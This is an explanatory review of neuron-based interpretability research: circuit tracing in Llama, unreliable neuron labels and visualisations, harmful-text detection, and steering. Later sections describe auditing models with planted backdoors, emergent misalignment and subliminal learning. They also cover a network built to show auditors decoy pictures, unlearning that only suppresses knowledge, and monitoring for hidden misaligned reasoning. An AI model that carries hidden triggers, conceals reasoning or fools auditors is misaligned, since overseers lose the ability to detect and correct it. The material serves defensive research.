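Researchers have used neurons to trace simple computations in language models, to find harmful text without labelled examples and to change what a model writes. Neurons match trained tools at some of these tasks and do worse at others. They are less useful for predicting how a model will behave, partly because a neuron's label can fit the examples that activate it most strongly and still be wrong.

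### Tracing a verb through Llama

To explain a model's answer, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components that can produce the answer almost on their own. They have usually built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders because they expected neurons to respond to too many unrelated things. Arora and colleagues tested that expectation in Llama-3.1-8B with a grammar task. The model reads the start of a sentence and should prefer the correct verb form. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, it should prefer "like" to "likes". Each sentence is paired with one that needs the other form, such as "The athlete that the manager".

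The team first estimated how much each neuron contributes to the choice of verb:

attribution = (*a* − *a*′) × slope

Here *a* is the neuron's activation on the sentence, *a*′ is its activation on the counterpart, and the slope is how much the model's preference for the right verb rises per unit of activation. If *a* is 4, *a*′ is 1 and the slope is 0.2, the attribution is 0.6.

The slope changes as the activation changes, so an older method measures it at several points between *a*′ and *a* (ten, in this study) and averages the results. Arora and colleagues instead treat the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers, set to the values they have on that sentence, so they need only one calculation. When the model multiplies two numbers, they also halve the credit each number gets. Otherwise, in 3 × 2 = 6, each factor would get credit for the whole 6, and the total would be 12.

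They then kept the neurons with the highest attributions, fixed all the others at their mean activations and measured

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_none) / (*m*_full − *m*_none)

where *m* is the preference for the right verb when only the circuit works, when no neurons work, and in the intact model. A perfect circuit scores 1. In a second test, they fixed the circuit's neurons and left the rest working. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should then fall to *m*_none.

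A circuit of about 200 neurons, in a model (Llama) that has roughly 458,000, came close to a perfect result on both tests, using sentences that were not used to find it. Circuits made of autoencoder features had to be about as large. A neuron is counted once for each word at which it is used, so the circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. It is still far larger than the two units that the small recurrent network of Lakretz and colleagues relied on for a similar task.

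Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the MLP block's output instead of the activations inside it. Each number in that output is a sum over every neuron in the layer. Circuits built from these numbers were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the activations.

In the autoencoder circuits, one of the parts could also be an error term, which stands for the reconstruction error and has no label.

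*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests why neurons can compete with learned features. A transcoder is a second network that imitates an MLP block using sparse features, each of which detects one direction in the running state and writes one vector back. A neuron in a current language model has two input vectors, so it seems to be a different kind of thing. But when its gate is wide open, its activation is close to *g* × *u*, where *g* = *x* · *w*_gate and *u* = *x* · *w*_up, and

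*g* × *u* = ((*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²) / 4

A large positive activation therefore requires a large *g* + *u*, which measures how well the running state matches the single vector *w*_gate + *w*_up. A large negative activation requires a large *g* − *u*, which measures the match with *w*_gate − *w*_up. So each of the neuron's two poles behaves roughly like one transcoder feature. According to the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

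### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also asked an instruction-trained version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that substantially affected the answer. They picked 23 of these with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

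They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the group for states. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

An earlier study of another model had found the same six groups, so the team knew what to look for when they chose the 23 neurons. The steering results are better evidence, because the answers changed as expected from each group's supposed role. But the team chose the factor separately for each group, which may make the effects look stronger than they would at a fixed value.

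Some of the labels would have been little use without the circuit, because a reader would not have guessed from them that the neurons help to answer a question about Dallas. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group has a label mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un".

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had an especially consistent effect. Its description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of 50 questions of the same kind, varying its activation from zero to twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The neuron is specific to one step of the reasoning and works for many states, so it isn't a grandmother cell for any of them.

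*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory project on the smaller model Gemma-2-2B, also started from neurons with a large effect on the answer. Many of these neurons had stable roles across prompts, such as tracking a person or thing. These roles did not show up when all neurons were analyzed together. The project tested only a few settings, so it is unclear how widely this applies.

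### Labels that change with the text

A neuron's label is useful for prediction if it tells people which new inputs will activate the neuron. People usually write the label by reading the passages that activate the neuron most and looking for a theme, so the label depends on where the passages come from.

For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues searched several bodies of text for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT. The sentences from one source often had an obvious theme, but those from another source suggested a different theme for the same neuron. Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons researchers moved away from studying single neurons.

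For example, suppose a neuron responds to long lists of any kind. Its top passages would be lists of ingredients in a collection of recipes and lists of actors in a collection of film reviews. A researcher with only the recipes would label it a food neuron, and all of the top 60 passages would support the label. To discover the mistake, the researcher would need a different kind of text, such as a few film reviews, because the top passages from more recipes would still be lists of ingredients.

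Newer methods check a label against activations before accepting it. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that drafts an explanation of a neuron, compares it with the neuron's activations and revises it. In three open language models, these explanations matched the activations better than explanations written in one pass. The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested also predicted activity well, at least against random text. Tested descriptions like these are better than untested labels, but they can still fail on kinds of text missing from the test.

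### Pictures that mislead

Pictures of what a unit prefers have similar problems, and activation maximisation adds a new one. Leavitt and Morcos retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a unit that responds to images of random noise but whose "optimal" image is a plain grey square.

To see how this is possible, let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the distances of an image's pixels from middle grey, and suppose the unit computes

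activation = constant − (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …)

In a noise image with 10,000 pixels and a typical distance of 1 from grey, the sum is about 10,000. If photographs have more contrast, their sums are larger, so they all activate the unit less than noise does. The sum is smallest when every pixel is exactly grey, so activation maximisation would find a grey square, which looks nothing like the images in the dataset that activate the unit most.

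Someone could also make the picture misleading on purpose. One design by Geirhos and colleagues (2023) adds a small circuit to the network that distinguishes natural images from synthetic ones. The unit then passes on its normal activation for a natural image and a decoy's activation for a synthetic one. Activation maximisation uses synthetic images throughout, so it produces a picture of whatever most strongly activates the decoy, while the network classifies photographs as before. An auditor who relied on such pictures would have to trust whoever supplied the network.

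Pictures may still help people predict what activates a unit in ordinary networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 answers.

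In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people did no better on newer networks than on GoogLeNet, from 2014, even though some were much larger or had been trained on far more images. This is evidence against the idea that units become easier to interpret as networks improve. It doesn't directly conflict with Cammarata's findings on retrained versions of InceptionV1, because he changed the design of one network and judged the units himself, while Zimmermann and colleagues compared existing networks using people who had no stake in the result.

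The task is also fairly easy, because one of the two photographs is among those that activate the unit most and the other is among those that activate it least. Someone could do well at it and still be unable to predict the many activations in between. People would probably do well on element 1199, since they could easily pick the monarch from each pair, but most monarchs activate it much less than the ones used in the task would.

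Predicting what a unit will do is also easier than predicting what the model will do. Leavitt and Morcos complain that researchers often offer explanations meant for people without testing them on people. Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the network. In one experiment, the maps did not help people predict the network's answers, and in a later one they helped only slightly. Labels for neurons need the same kind of test, in which some people see the labels, others don't, and both groups predict what the model will do.

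### Detecting harmful text

Companies that run language models want to detect dangerous requests and answers. The usual detectors are classifiers trained on labelled text or labelled model activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to detect them without labels by using neurons already in the model.

Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected each neuron using the passages that activate it most, an automated description of it, and the words it makes more likely according to the J-lens. In open-weight models, the selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

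The method is therefore most useful when there are no labelled examples yet, such as when a new kind of misuse appears. Looking at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it should also prevent some mistakes, like the one in the automated description of the "John" neuron.

If harmful texts are as rare as monarch butterflies are in ImageNet, most of the texts a neuron flags could be harmless even if its false positive rate is low. Such a neuron might be good enough to select texts for a second, more expensive check, but not to decide which texts to block.

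### Steering with a neuron's output vector

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it writes. A common method adds a vector *v* to the running state:

new state = old state + *c* × *v*

where *c* sets the strength. Researchers usually obtain *v* from examples, such as the average difference between the model's activations on polite and rude text. An MLP neuron already has a fixed output vector, so Shone and Dunlap used that as *v*. These vectors steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

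This result is better for neurons than the one on detection, plausibly because a detector has to respond to every form of a harmful request, and one neuron may cover only some of them. A steering vector only has to push the model in the right direction. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B also did well in a steering test, when Yona and colleagues activated them without the name. Since steering does not depend on when a neuron is normally active, success at it is weak evidence that the neuron is selective.

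Broader behaviours may require many more neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) looked for the neurons behind the safe behaviour that models learn in their final training. It found that copying the activations of only these neurons, about 5% of the total, into a less safe model restored over 90% of the safety performance and left general ability unchanged. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons.

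Many of these "safety neurons" were also important for helpfulness, which required different activations from them. So they are not selective for safety in the way a monarch unit is supposed to be selective for monarchs. The paper argues that this overlap helps explain why training a model to be safer can make it less helpful.

### Looking for hidden behaviours

An auditor may need to find out whether further training has given a model a behaviour that its developer doesn't know about or hasn't disclosed. Shone and Dunlap took further-trained models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the models had backdoors, which are bad behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally.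 Others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The approach is practical because further training had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, so labels from the original model still apply to the new one. However, the method requires the original model. Researchers had also planted all the faults, and a fault that developed by accident might be spread more thinly across the neurons.

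Shone and Dunlap also studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They tested unlearning methods on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. A model should get the questions wrong if the knowledge has been removed, but it would also get them wrong if the knowledge were still there and training had only suppressed the answers. They found that most of the methods they tested seem to suppress the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalise seem to work somewhat like a backdoor triggered by the topic.

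The most useful application of neurons so far may be checking whether a model has lost information or still has it but doesn't show it in its output, since a test score alone can't distinguish the two. A network in an ablation study can likewise fail a test without having lost the information it needs.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, were less successful at switching off backdoors. They steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction from a trained classifier instead of a neuron. This worked no better than steering in random directions, and without that comparison some of the attempts might have looked like partial successes. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a backdoor would not know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could miss damage that steering did to the models' written answers.

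### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested very many places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using a BERT model with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple classifier using the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance.

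Chance only partly explains the second result. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a classifier can use the activations for a word such as "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues list similar failures of other methods, including sparse autoencoders that found seemingly meaningful features in random transformers.

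They propose running each method on a copy of the network with random weights. If a classifier predicts sentiment with 80% accuracy from the trained network and 70% from the random copy, only the ten-point difference is evidence of something the network learned. When they applied this kind of test to classifiers, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) claims that people can detect concepts from individual coordinates of a transformer's activations without training a detector. In networks with random weights, at most 11 of 175 concepts were detectable, so the result depends on what the networks had learned.

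Méloux and colleagues consider the random network a very weak baseline, but they are more concerned that several explanations can fit the same evidence. For example, the available photographs may not distinguish a unit that responds to monarchs from one that responds to orange and black patterns. Ablation doesn't always settle the question, because a network can have several mechanisms that can each produce the answer alone. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found multiple incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and comparing it with specific alternatives.

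### From a vague claim to a testable one

Leavitt and Morcos made a related argument five years earlier. They thought that pictures and labels give people a feeling of understanding that may be unrelated to the network, and that researchers should make claims that an experiment could disprove. They showed how to improve a claim about selective neurons step by step.

No experiment could refute the claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network), because "foundation" has no clear meaning. A more specific version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers will find selective neurons. This is testable but weak, since some neurons will be selective by chance and others may be selective without being useful. A better version predicts that removing selective neurons will lower accuracy.

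The strongest version of their hypothesis is about a particular feature, such as curves. If it is right, removing a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and removing a more selective neuron should lower it further. A rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves in a mixture of neurons. In that case, removing the mixture should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

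Zhou and colleagues came fairly close to this standard in ablations published in 2018, because they scored each class separately and compared single units with mixtures. But they used random mixtures, which are unlikely to match the mixture that best represents beds. The rival hypothesis predicts damage from ablating that mixture.

Together with the failures in earlier sections, these arguments suggest five checks for anyone who claims to have found a selective unit:

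| Check | A case where it matters |
|---|---|
| Run the same search on a network with random weights | Méloux and colleagues could predict sentiment from an untrained BERT |
| Measure recall and false positives on the whole test set, including similar classes | GoogLeNet's best bus unit had no buses among its 100 strongest images |
| Remove the unit and score every class separately, with random units as a control | Removing the bed unit cost 0.2 points overall but 23 points for youth hostels |
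| Choose the unit on one set of data and test it on data from another source | A neuron that seemed to detect titles of academic papers responded more often to section headings |
| If the unit can steer the model, compare it with random directions and read what the model writes | Harabor and colleagues found that a plausible direction did no better than random ones |

Untrained networks contain units with a weak preference for faces, so the random network can score above zero. The test is how much better the trained unit does.

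### From single neurons to complex behaviour

A unit could pass all five checks and still explain little of what a model does. In the grammar task, the model only has to choose between two forms of a verb. Yet when Arora and colleagues included the connections between neurons, they started with the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and have since built an automated system to group and describe the neurons.

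inneratom-ai found that preserving everything a model predicts takes far more neurons. A program could summarise them, but people would also have to check the summary.

Long tasks are also harder to explain with neuron labels. An agent that breaks into a computer system may write thousands of tokens, and a key decision may depend on something it read much earlier. Labels for the neurons active at one token would not show how the earlier text led to that decision. A researcher would have to connect many circuits across the whole task, but the published neuron circuits mostly cover a single short answer.

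Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities with such cases in mind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey presents the change as a response to urgent needs, so it isn't evidence that the original aim was impossible.
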